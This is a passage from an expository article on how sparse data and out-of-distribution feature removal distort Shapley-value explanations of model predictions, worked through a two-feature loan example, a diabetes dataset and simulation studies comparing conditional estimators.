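# Errors in Shapley explanations caused by sparse data and by out-of-distribution feature removal

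## How a Shapley explanation is computed and what counts as an error

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's features. If a bank's model gives an applicant a credit score of 700, and the average applicant gets 614, the explanation divides the 86-point difference among features such as the applicant's steady job and home ownership. Methods that do this are called feature attribution methods. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing the difference in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee based a family of explanation methods called SHAP on this rule in 2017, and SHAP made the rule popular for explaining models.

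Some of the demand for explanations comes from the law. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite European data-protection law and the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Researchers also use Shapley explanations to look for risk factors for disease and patterns of fraud.

A feature's share depends on what the model would have output without that feature. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so the software has to fill in a value, which can introduce two kinds of error. The software may average over past cases that resemble the current one and find too few for a stable average. Or it may take values from elsewhere and create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, for which the output means little. Correcting one of these errors often causes the other.

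### A loan score with two features

Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job, and whether the applicant owns a home. It gives these scores:

| | Owns a home | Does not own a home |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 700 | 600 |
| No steady job | 550 | 500 |

The applicant has both and scores 700. For now, let "removing" a feature mean setting it to "no". A coalition is a set of features treated as known while the others are treated as removed. The value function v(S) gives the model's output for a coalition S. The four coalitions have the values v(none) = 500, v(job) = 600, v(home) = 550 and v(both) = 700.

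We now reveal the features one at a time. The job adds 600 − 500 = 100 points if it comes first and 700 − 550 = 150 if it comes after the home. Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 125 points. The home adds 50 points when it comes first and 100 when it comes second, so its value is 75. The two values add up to 200, the full difference between 500 and 700. Each feature adds more when it comes second because the model gives a bonus of 50 points for having both, and averaging over the orders splits that bonus evenly.

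For d features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those members and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange whatever follows i. With two features both fractions equal one half.

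An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is four here and over a million for twenty features, so many methods sample the orders at random. This adds a sampling error, which shrinks as more orders are sampled. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give its variance as inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Sampling more orders does not remove errors in v itself.

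### Four axioms about the value function

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other formula satisfies four particular axioms at once. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, give them in a form that comes to this:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
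- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof of uniqueness breaks v into simple pieces, as the loan case illustrates. Above the starting 500, v consists of 100 points for any coalition that contains the job, 50 points for any that contains the home, and 50 more for the coalition that contains both. Dummy and efficiency give the job all of the 100 and the home all of its own 50. Symmetry and efficiency split the last 50 in half. Linearity lets us add up the pieces, which gives the same 125 and 75 as before. Every value function breaks up in this way, so the axioms allow only one answer.

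All four constrain v rather than the model, and v depends both on the model and on how the analyst removes features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) emphasized this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Suppose the bank in the loan case stops using home ownership, so that the score is 600 with a steady job and 500 without. Suppose also that v(S) is the average score of the applicants who match this one on the known features, and that 80% of homeowners have a steady job, against 60% of all applicants. Then v(none) = 560, v(home) = 580, and v(job) and v(both) are both 600. The home adds 20 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 10, although the model doesn't use it.

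The dummy axiom still holds here, because home ownership does add something to v. But an applicant who thinks the axiom applies to the model itself will wrongly conclude that the bank scores people on whether they own a home. *The Explanation Game* (2019) traces several misleading attributions to the choice of v and concludes that satisfying the axioms does not make an explanation relevant.

### Rules for removing a feature

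A value function takes a set of features, but the model needs a value for every feature, so a removal rule specifies how to fill in the removed features or average over them. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 explanation methods, many of them not based on Shapley values, all work by simulating the removal of features. Training a separate model for every coalition of features would avoid filling in, but Chen and colleagues object that the result hardly counts as an explanation of the original model.

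To compare the rules, suppose that 48% of applicants have a steady job and own a home, 12% have only the job, 12% have only the home, and 28% have neither. So 60% have a steady job, 60% own a home, and 80% of the people with one also have the other. In the table, x_S stands for the known values of the explained case, b for a reference input, and X_R for the replacement values of the removed features. E means an average over those replacement values. The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to the original model, which uses both features.

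| Removal rule | Value function v(S) | What it needs | Job | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, b_R) | one reference input b | 125 | 75 |
| Marginal | E f(x_S, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(X_R) | whole rows of data | 53 | 33 |
| Product of marginals | E f(x_S, X_R), with each removed feature drawn from its own p(X_i) | each column of data separately | 56 | 36 |
| Uniform | E f(x_S, X_R), with each removed feature drawn evenly from its range | the range of each feature | 68.75 | 43.75 |
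| Conditional | E f(x_S, X_R), with X_R drawn from p(X_R given X_S = x_S) | rows that match x_S, or a model of how the features depend on each other | 48 | 38 |

Baseline removal replaces each removed feature's value with a fixed reference value, as the first calculation did with "no". It needs no data beyond the reference, but the results depend heavily on which reference the analyst picks. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model in which an all-zeros baseline gives a person's gender either 0 or −10 points, depending only on which gender is coded as zero.

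Marginal removal, also called interventional removal, replaces the removed features with values from other rows, called the background data, regardless of what is known about the explained case. With the job known and the home removed, 60% of the replacement values are "yes", so v(job) = 0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 600 = 660. Each of these evaluations runs the model on a hybrid input that combines values from the explained case and another row. KernelSHAP, the SHAP method that works with any model, uses this rule. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast version for decision-tree models, also use it by default.

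Product-of-marginals removal draws each removed feature separately, so the removed features also lose their connection with one another. Quantitative Input Influence, an auditing method from 2016, works this way. In the loan case, the difference appears only when both features are removed. Drawing whole rows then gives an average score of 614, while drawing each column separately gives 608, because fewer of the resulting applicants have both a job and a home. Uniform removal draws each feature evenly from its range, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

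Conditional removal, also called observational, averages over the values that the removed features take when the known features have their observed values. Of the applicants with a steady job, 80% own a home, so v(job) = 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 600 = 680, compared with 660 under marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional averages, then suggested marginal ones as a substitute because conditional averages are hard to compute. The difficulty is slight with yes-or-no features, but Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which very few people in any dataset will share exactly.

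### The two possible targets

The five rules give the same applicant's job values ranging from 48 to 125 points, and all are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey call a similar case "disagreement without error". An explanation is in error only relative to some quantity it was supposed to measure. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the two main candidates for that quantity their names.

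An explanation that is true to the model describes how the model computes its output. For example, it shows how the score changes when only the entry for "steady job" changes. Marginal removal measures this effect and always gives zero to a feature that the model does not use.

An explanation that is true to the data describes what one can infer about the output from the features among real cases. For example, it uses the score one should expect after learning only that an applicant has a steady job. Applicants with steady jobs are also more likely to have a home, so the expected score rises to 680. Conditional removal measures this expected score, and it moves some of the credit from the job to the home. The job gets 48 points and the home 38, compared with 53 and 33 under marginal removal. If jobs and homes were independent, the two targets would coincide.

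### Observation bias and structural bias

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take the conditional value as the target and work out how an estimate can miss it. Their argument needs three versions of the value function. Let v be the true conditional one, which nobody can observe in practice. Let v_N be the estimate that an analyst gets from N rows with some chosen removal rule or estimator. And let v_∞ be the value on which that same estimate would settle if the supply of rows were unlimited. Subtracting v_∞ and adding it back gives

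φᵢ(v_N) − φᵢ(v) = [ φᵢ(v_N) − φᵢ(v_∞) ] + [ φᵢ(v_∞) − φᵢ(v) ]

The left side is the total error in feature i's Shapley value. The bracket containing v_N is the observation bias, which comes from having finitely many rows. The bracket containing v is the structural bias, which would remain with unlimited rows because the rule or the estimator rests on a false assumption.

By linearity, each bracket is itself the Shapley value of an error in v, so the error in the explanation is bounded. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition outputs. If no coalition output is off by more than ε, no difference is off by more than 2ε, and neither is the average. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies Shapley values to pruning context, uses this bound and adds a separate term for the random sampling of orders. The bound is not very useful when ε is large relative to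 the Shapley values. If each coalition output can be off by 20 points, a Shapley value could in principle be off by 40, which is more than the home's 38.

To illustrate the split, suppose the analyst has records of only ten past applicants: six with both a job and a home, one with only a job, and three with neither. The true conditional value of the applicant's job is 48 points.

| Removal rule | Job's value from ten rows | With unlimited rows | Observation bias | Structural bias | Total error |
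|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 125 | 125 | 0 | +77 | +77 |
| Marginal | 37.5 | 53 | −15.5 | +5 | −10.5 |
| Conditional | 27.9 | 48 | −20.1 | 0 | −20.1 |

Conditional removal would converge to the target with enough data, but on this sample it does worse than marginal removal. All six homeowners on file have a steady job, so once the home is known, the job appears to add nothing. In the population, one homeowner in five has no steady job, but a sample of six can easily include no such person. Marginal removal computes the corresponding average from all ten rows, and baseline removal uses none. Much of the baseline's error of 77 arises because it compares the applicant with a score of 500, while the target uses the average of 614. In the marginal row, the two parts of the error have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a small total error does not show that both parts are small.

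Zhao and colleagues call an explanation over-informative when its observation bias is large in absolute size, and under-informative when its structural bias is. An over-informative explanation typically credits uninformative features because it reflects chance patterns in the sample. An under-informative explanation typically misses information that features share. But the names can mislead, because the definitions depend only on the bias's absolute size. For example, the conditional estimate in the table counts as over-informative even though it gives an informative feature too little credit.

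Their example of an under-informative explanation has two features that record the same price in two currencies, with x₁ always equal to 2x₂. The formulas 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ therefore both equal 21x₂ for every real case. If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and both features average zero, a method that treats the features as independent assigns 20 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ under the first formula, but 2 and 19 under the second. The conditional values are 10.5 each under both formulas. More rows of data would not help the method that assumes independence, because its error comes from treating the two prices as if they could vary separately.

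Stronger assumptions usually lower one part of the error, the observation bias, and raise the other. Conditional removal needs enough rows to cover the combinations of all the features. Marginal removal needs enough to cover only the combinations of the removed features, because it assumes that the known features make no difference to them. Baseline removal estimates nothing from the data, so it has no observation bias at any sample size. Each assumption makes the estimate steadier by leaving less to estimate, but moves it away from the target to the extent that the assumption is false. An analyst can also adjust this tradeoff gradually, for instance by counting everyone within 0.025 feet of 5.879 feet as a match. A wider band brings in more rows, but those rows are less like the explained case.

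This tendency has exceptions. Extra rows reduce observation bias without increasing structural bias. A strong assumption can also require more data. In the example of the two currencies, a hundred price levels produce a hundred combinations in real data, but drawing the columns separately produces ten thousand. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that product-of-marginals and uniform removal, though simple, do not necessarily require less data than conditional removal.

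Structural bias also has two sources. One is out-of-distribution inputs, which are hybrid inputs that the process behind the data would never or almost never produce, such as a bank client aged 20 with 25 years of work experience. On two public datasets, Zhao and colleagues classed between 45% and 90% of hybrid inputs as out-of-distribution, depending on the rule. The other source is giving realistic inputs the wrong weight. In the loan case, every combination of job and home occurs among real applicants, so the marginal rule's 5 points come entirely from wrong weights. The marginal rule treats 60% of people with steady jobs as homeowners, when the true share is 80%.

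In ordinary statistics, bias is the gap between the truth and the average result over many repeated samples, and variance is the scatter from one sample to the next. Observation bias includes that scatter. Chen and colleagues use the ordinary meaning when they correctly describe marginal estimates from randomly drawn rows as unbiased, even though any one such estimate will have some observation bias. Gnasso makes a similar split, in the usual vocabulary, for importance scores computed over a whole dataset. Sampling error there shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. But if the assumed form of dependence between the features is wrong, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. The possible size of that error grows with the square root of a standard measure of how far the assumed dependence is from the real one.

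Structural bias is also hard to measure, because measuring it requires the true conditional value, which is unknown for real data. Olsen and Christensen therefore use simulated data, drawing eight features from a known bell-shaped distribution so that they can calculate the true value and compare estimates with it.

This framework depends on treating the conditional value as the truth. Zhao and colleagues do so because they want explanations to help people discover things about the world behind the data. Gnasso holds that marginal and conditional values measure different quantities and that the choice between them is not settled. For someone who wants to know how the bank's model computes its score, the correct value for the job is 53 points. Measured against that value, marginal removal has no structural bias, and conditional removal gives a result 5 points too low no matter how many rows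 the bank collects.

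## False credit when no other row matches the case

The simplest way to estimate a conditional average is to look up the past cases that share the known values and average the model's outputs for them. To estimate v(job) in the loan case, the analyst takes every applicant on file with a steady job, runs the model on each and averages the scores. In general,

v(S) ≈ (sum of f over the rows that match the explained case on S) / (number of those rows)

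This method, exact matching, produced the conditional estimate of 27.9 points from ten rows in the loan example. It needs no assumption about how the features depend on each other, and it creates no hybrid inputs because it runs the model only on real rows. But it becomes unreliable when few or no other rows match the case being explained.

### How the matching rows run out

Sundararajan and Najmi write the method as a procedure that goes through the orders of the features one at a time:

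1. Start with all the rows and average the model's output over them.
2. Reveal the next feature, delete every remaining row that has a different value for it, and average again.
3. Credit the feature with the change in the average.
4. Continue until every feature is known, then average each feature's credit over all the orders.

A row that matches on both job and home also matches on job alone, so the set of matching rows never grows as features are added. The rows have to include the case being explained, or the set can become empty and leave nothing to average.

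With the same ten loan records as before (six applicants with both, one with only a job, three with neither), the two orders go like this:

| | Job first: rows left | Average score | Home first: rows left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 10 | 630 | 10 | 630 |
| One feature known | 7 | 685.7 | 6 | 700 |
| Both known | 6 | 700 | 6 | 700 |

The job gets 55.7 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 27.9. The home gets 70 points when it comes first and 14.3 when it comes second, which averages to 42.1.

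### Equal shares whatever the model does

If no other row shares any of the explained case's values, revealing any one feature leaves only that case's row. So v(S) equals f(x), the model's output for that case, for every nonempty coalition S. For the empty coalition, v is f̄, the average output over all rows.

In every order, the first feature revealed gets the whole difference f(x) − f̄, and each later feature gets f(x) − f(x) = 0. Each of the d features comes first in (d − 1)! of the d! orders, or one order in d. Therefore

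φᵢ = ( f(x) − f̄ ) / d

for every feature i. Sundararajan and Najmi make this point in a short remark, and its consequences are severe. The model affects the result only through its output for this case and its average output. If those two numbers are the same for a model that uses one feature and a model that uses ten, the two models get identical explanations.

The result satisfies all the Shapley axioms. Every feature adds the same amount to any given coalition, so symmetry requires equal shares. The model may treat the features very differently, but the estimated value function no longer reflects those differences.

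A single feature whose value appears in no other row is enough to cause an error. Whenever that feature is revealed, the average over matching rows becomes f(x), and the feature gets credit for all of the remaining difference between the previous average and f(x).

### A noise feature that gets half the credit

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model outputs ten times the first feature, the signal, and ignores the second, the noise. The analyst has 100 rows and wants to explain a case with a signal of 1 and a noise value of 5, for which the model outputs 10. No other row has a noise value near 5.

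| Known features | True conditional average | Exact-match estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 0 |
| Signal | 10 | 10 |
| Noise | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Only the third estimate is wrong. The noise is independent of the signal, so knowing the noise should leave the expected output at 0. But the only row with a noise value of 5 is the explained case, so the average over matching rows is that case's own output. The noise then gets 10 points when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for a Shapley value of 5. The correct values are 0 for the noise and 10 for the signal.

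Exact matching can fail even without an outlier like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example. If the noise value were an ordinary 0.31746, recorded to many decimal places, it would very probably be unique among 100 rows, and the noise would still get 5 points. Outliers matter more for methods that also accept near matches.

### When more rows help

More data does fix the error if values repeat. Suppose the noise feature takes only a few distinct values, and k other rows share the explained case's value. The estimate for "noise known" is then the average of the case's own output, 10, and the k other outputs, which average 0 over repeated samples because the noise is independent of the signal. The noise adds nothing when it comes second, so its false credit is half of this estimate, or 5/(k + 1) on average. Each of the other outputs has a standard deviation of 10, so the credit varies from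 sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5√k/(k + 1).

| Other rows that match (k) | Average false credit | Standard deviation across samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

These figures assume that the dataset has enough rows for the overall average to be 0. When no other row matches the case, the result is wrong by the same amount every time, so an analyst who drew fresh samples to check it would get the same result.

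When there are many features, a case may have no matching rows even if each feature's values repeat often. With 1,000 rows and twenty independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, every feature revealed halves the number of matching rows, so after ten features only about one other row is left. Features in the second half of an order then get almost no credit, whatever the model does with them. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the *shapr* software package, report that almost all the other packages they reviewed compute only marginal values, so most users will not run into this particular error by accident.

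Continuous features are a different matter, because the chance that a second row has exactly the same value is zero at any sample size. To see the effect in the loan case, add a column with the exact arrival time of each application, and suppose that no two applications ever arrive at the same instant. The model ignores the arrival time, which is also unrelated to jobs and homes, so its correct value is 0. Exact matching gives these results instead:

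| Feature | Ten rows | Unlimited rows | True conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 18.6 | 27 | 48 |
| Home | 25.7 | 22 | 38 |
| Arrival time | 25.7 | 37 | 0 |

With unlimited rows, the estimates for the job alone and the home alone become exact. But the arrival time still identifies a single applicant, and it gets the largest share of the 86 points.

Zhao and colleagues say that exact matching has no structural bias, because its estimate converges to the true conditional average as the data grow. This is correct for values that repeat, but for continuous values it conflicts with their own definition of structural bias as the error that would remain with unlimited rows. In their example, the estimate for "noise known" stays at 10 however many rows the analyst collects, so the 5 points of false credit are structural bias, although Zhao and colleagues count them as observation bias.

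Real measurements fall between these two cases because people record them to a limited number of digits. If incomes are recorded to the dollar and spread evenly over 100,000 possible values, a million rows give about ten matches for each income. Getting ten matches on both income and a second feature of the same kind would take about 100 billion rows.

### The diabetes study

Sundararajan and Najmi tested exact matching on a public dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The dataset has ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later, using a fitting method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero. The model used only three features, with weights of 399 for body mass index, 291 for one of the serum measurements and 4.9 for blood pressure. The other seven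 features, including age and sex, had no effect on its output.

Such a model is an easy test because anyone can see which features it uses. Exact matching gave credit to the seven unused features, while baseline removal gave them zero. This result alone does not prove that sparse data caused the false credit, because bodily measurements tend to be correlated, and an unused feature that is correlated with a used one can get conditional credit even with unlimited data.

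A second test separates the two explanations better. In the original data, some patients shared values, most obviously for sex, so exact matching could still average over some groups of patients, and body mass index got more varied attributions than sex across the 20 patients explained. Sundararajan and Najmi report that after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions. Noise that small barely changes the correlations between features or the model's predictions, but it makes every value unique. They don't plot this result, but it follows directly from the equal-shares formula.

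If a patient's prediction is 50 points above the average, each feature gets 5 points, so the seven features the model doesn't use get 35 of the 50. Someone checking the model for discrimination would conclude that a patient's sex matters exactly as much as body mass index, even though the model ignores sex.

The obvious fix is to accept near matches, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how near a match should be. They first counted a patient as a match if every known feature was within 0.1 standard deviations of the explained patient's value, then tried 0.2. The two thresholds gave different attributions, for example for s2, a serum measurement that the model does not use.

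A rough calculation shows how little these windows help once several features are known. Of the 442 patients, about 330 were in the part of the data used for training. If the features were independent and bell-shaped, an average patient would have about this many others within the window:

| Known features | Within 0.1 standard deviations | Within 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 52 |
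| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

There would be more matches if the features were correlated, and fewer for unusual patients. But with ten features, most coalitions contain at least four, and doubling the window allows matching on only about one more feature before the matches run out. More elaborate methods weight rows by similarity or train a second model to fill the gaps, but these have their own errors.

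### Up to 100,000 rows and an irrelevant feature

The diabetes data covers only 442 patients, too few to show how many rows would be enough. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied this question with simulated data in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. Their data has three independent, bell-shaped features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their model computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores the third feature. They explained its output of 60 for the case (3, −3, 10), where the correct Shapley values are 30, 30 and 0.

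They measured the third feature's importance relative to the average of the other two, so the right answer is 0 and equal shares give 1. Exact matching gave 1, as the formula predicts: each feature gets 20 points. The other methods varied greatly in how much data they needed:

| Method | Relative importance of the irrelevant feature |
|---|---|
| Exact matching | 1 |
| Sampling from a smoothed version of the data | above 1 with about 1,000 rows, near 0 with more than 10,000 |
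| Second model trained to predict the output from the known features | above 1 with about 1,000 rows, still above 1 with 100,000 |
| Marginal or baseline removal | low even with 10 rows |

Smoothing can do worse than exact matching because it corrects some of the estimates and not others. Values of 3 and −3 are uncommon, but with enough rows there are others nearby, so the estimates for x₁ alone and x₂ alone come out near their correct value of 30. No other row has an x₃ value near 10, so the estimate for x₃ alone stays near 60, the output for the explained case, when it should be 0. The Shapley formula then gives 15 points each to x₁ and x₂, which the model uses, and 30 to x₃, which it ignores.

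For the method that trains a second model, the ratio fell toward 1 as the data grew, when it should have fallen toward 0. Yeh and colleagues explain this with their proof that the second model that best fits a finite dataset reproduces the exact-match estimates.

The simulation is deliberately harsh. A true draw from that bell curve would almost never be ten standard deviations from the mean, so the results have little bearing on ordinary cases. They are more relevant to the odd rows that people often want explained, such as a rare transaction or a mistyped entry. The good result for marginal and baseline removal is also less impressive than it looks, because both rules give no credit to an unused feature at any sample size. The simulated features are independent, so ignoring dependence between features does not hurt marginal removal here.

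## Estimating conditional values from limited data

For most coalitions, few or no other rows match the explained case, so a practical estimator of the conditional average must also learn from rows that don't match. Monte Carlo estimators use those rows to produce replacement values for the removed features, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. Regression estimators instead learn to predict the output directly from the known features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested about twenty methods of these two types, and dozens more in an appendix.

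### Weighting similar rows

Kernel weighting lets every row count, but gives more weight to rows that resemble the explained case. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, measure how far each row x is from the explained case x* on the known features:

D² = (x*_S − x_S)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (x*_S − x_S) / |S|

Here Σ_S is the covariance matrix of the known features. With one known feature, D is simply the difference in standard deviations. The row then gets the weight

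w = exp( −D² / 2σ² )

where the bandwidth σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The method joins the explained case's known values to each row's values for the removed features, runs the model on the result, and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

With a bandwidth of σ = 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.01. A small bandwidth therefore works much like matching and has the same shortage of rows. A very large one weights all rows equally, which is marginal removal. Aas and colleagues either fix σ at 0.1 or choose it with a statistical criterion that balances closeness of fit against flexibility. The bandwidth needs to be small when features are strongly dependent but can be large when they are independent.

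No bandwidth works well when many features are known, because even the nearest rows are then far away. Aas and colleagues found that kernel weighting performed very well for coalitions of up to about three known features, but worse than simpler assumptions for larger ones. They therefore suggest using kernel weighting for the small coalitions and a Gaussian model for the rest. In a model with ten features, 847 of the 1,022 coalitions that need an estimate have more than three known features.

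### Gaussian and copula models

A Gaussian model assumes that the features jointly follow a multivariate bell curve. The analyst then needs only the features' means, variances and covariances, which for ten features come to 65 numbers. Every row helps to estimate all of them, whichever coalition is in question. Given the known features, the removed ones again follow a bell curve, centred on

μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x*_S − μ_S)

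where μ stands for the means, and Σ_RS holds the covariances between removed and known features. Take two features in standard units with a correlation of 0.8. If the first has the value 2, the second follows a bell curve with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. The analyst can draw replacement values from that curve even if no row has a first feature anywhere near 2.

With few rows, the covariance estimates are imprecise, and with fewer rows than features, Σ_SS may have no inverse, in which case the formula cannot be computed. The larger risk is that the data aren't bell-shaped, which more rows cannot fix. A Gaussian copula relaxes the Gaussian assumption by converting each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to positions on a bell curve, doing the Gaussian calculation there, and converting the results back. Each feature keeps its observed distribution, and only the dependence between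 features has to be Gaussian. Neither method handles categories such as occupation unless the analyst first recodes them as numbers.

### Generative models

Generative models learn the dependence between features without assuming a formula for it. One of them, the conditional inference tree, sorts the rows into groups by their known features. It splits a group only where a statistical test shows that the removed features differ between the two parts. To explain a case, the method finds the case's group and draws values for the removed features from the rows in it.

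With few rows, such tests detect only strong dependence, so the tree stops splitting early. A tree with no splits draws from every row, so the estimate becomes the marginal one. This error counts as observation bias because more rows would produce more splits, even though it looks like the result of falsely assuming independence.

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few hidden numbers and rebuilds the row from them. It adds a second encoder that estimates the hidden numbers from the known features alone. One network then covers all coalitions, whereas conditional inference trees need a separate tree for each. Yeh and colleagues object that the rows this network generates may not keep the known values, so a coalition that includes "steady job" could produce applicants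 without one. VAEAC, a related network that Olsen and colleagues tested, avoids this by filling in only the removed features.

### Regressions and the surrogate model

The regression estimators work because the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of outputs. A regression that predicts f(x) from x_S with the smallest possible squared error therefore gives the conditional average, v(S).

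An analyst can train one regression per coalition, which takes 254 regressions for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. Their accuracy depends on their form as well as on the amount of data. Suppose the model multiplies two standard normal features with correlation ρ. Given the first feature, the expected output is ρx₁², which a straight-line regression can't fit however many rows there are. A flexible regression can learn the curve, but with few rows it also learns chance patterns in the sample.

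The alternative is to train a single surrogate model for all coalitions. Frye and colleagues replace randomly chosen features in each row with a value that never occurs in the data, and train a neural network to predict the original model's output from the remaining features. Olsen and colleagues' version pairs each row with every coalition, so 1,000 rows of eight features become 254,000 training examples. These examples still contain only 1,000 different cases and their outputs.

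Yeh and colleagues prove that a perfectly fitted surrogate reproduces exact matching. For any coalition S, the surrogate receives the same input for all training rows that share the same known values, so it must give those rows the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the model's average output over those rows, which is the exact-match estimate. If every row's values are unique, the surrogate therefore gives every feature an equal share of the credit.

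The usual reply is that, in practice, regularisation keeps a surrogate from reaching that perfect fit, through penalties or early stopping that prevent it from fitting every detail. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation can have this effect. Frye and colleagues choose the network's size and learning rate by its error on held-out rows, where memorised outputs are of little use. The reply is good for ordinary cases but weaker for rare ones, which make up so little of the held-out data that errors on them hardly affect the choice.

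### TreeSHAP's path-dependent estimate

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP takes its averages from the decision tree it explains. The tree stores a count of the training rows that went down each branch. At a split on a known feature, the algorithm follows the explained case's branch. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their counts.

Suppose the loan model is a tree that splits on the job first and then on the home. For v(job), the algorithm goes down the steady-job branch, where 80% of the rows have a home, and gets 680, the correct conditional average. For v(home), it reaches the job split first, weights the two branches 60% and 40%, and gets 640. That is the marginal average, and the conditional one is 670. A tree that splits on the home first gives every applicant the same score, but its explanations differ:

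| Method | Job | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional removal | 48 | 38 |
| Marginal removal | 53 | 33 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, job split first | 63 | 23 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, home split first | 38 | 48 |

In both trees the feature at the first split gets too much credit. Frye and colleagues saw the same pattern in a random forest trained on survey data about drug use. The forest's path-dependent values were close to the marginal ones, but larger for the most predictive feature, which trees tend to split on first.

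The method also replaces exact known values with ranges. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a tree splits at 10, so the method treats a known value of 8 only as "below 10". More rows would not fix either problem, because the tree stays the same, so both are structural bias. Aas and colleagues say the method can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

### Simulations with known true values

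Olsen and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated data. They drew eight features from a multivariate normal distribution in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and features further apart were less correlated. They trained models on 1,000 rows and explained the predictions for 250 further cases. The models ranged from a linear model to one with curved effects and interactions.

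With uncorrelated features, the assumption behind marginal removal held, so it was nearly as accurate as the best methods. Conditional inference trees also did very well, presumably because they made few splits. With correlated features, the Gaussian and copula models were usually the most accurate, and at high correlations marginal removal was often the worst. Among the methods that did not assume the right distribution, generative models did best at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of these was usually projection pursuit regression, a flexible regression trained separately for each coalition. The single surrogates were generally less accurate than separate regressions.

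The Gaussian model had an advantage in these tests because the data were Gaussian. When Olsen and colleagues drew the features from the skewed Burr distribution, a method that assumed that distribution ranked first. VAEAC generally ranked second, and the Gaussian model did worse than it had on Gaussian data.

Olsen and colleagues also repeated the experiments with 100 and 5,000 training rows, and some of them with 20,000. The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same, except that marginal removal did relatively better with 100 rows and relatively worse with 5,000 or more. Its structural bias stays the same as the data grow, while the observation bias of the other methods shrinks. Errors tended to fall with more rows, but Olsen and colleagues caution against comparing errors directly across sizes, because they retrained the explained model at each size. The study is therefore more useful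 for choosing a method than for deciding how many rows are enough.

Even a small correlation between features can make conditional estimation worthwhile. In a simulation by Aas and colleagues with three normally distributed features, a linear model and 2,000 rows, all the conditional methods beat marginal removal once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With only three features, 2,000 rows cover the feature space well.

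### A score for real data

Real data come without true Shapley values, so Frye and colleagues proposed a score that does not need them. Olsen and colleagues call it MSE_v:

MSE_v = average of [ f(x) − v̂(S, x) ]² over test cases x and coalitions S

where v̂ is the estimated value function. It compares the estimate with the model's full output, which is not the quantity that v̂ is supposed to equal. To see why this still works, write v for the true conditional average and split the difference:

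f − v̂ = (f − v) + (v − v̂)

Squaring and averaging gives

E(f − v̂)² = E(f − v)² + 2E[ (f − v)(v − v̂) ] + E(v − v̂)²

The middle term is zero because, among cases that share the known values, v and v̂ are both constant and f − v averages zero, v being the average of f. The remaining terms are the estimation error, E(v − v̂)², and the variation in the output that comes from the removed features, E(f − v)². No estimator can reduce the second, since it depends only on the model and the data.

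The argument requires test cases that the estimator has not seen. Otherwise exact matching would get a perfect score of 0 on unique rows, because its estimate would be the same output it is scored against.

We can calculate both parts in the loan case. If we know only an applicant's job, no estimate can match every score, because applicants with a steady job score 700 or 600 depending on their home.

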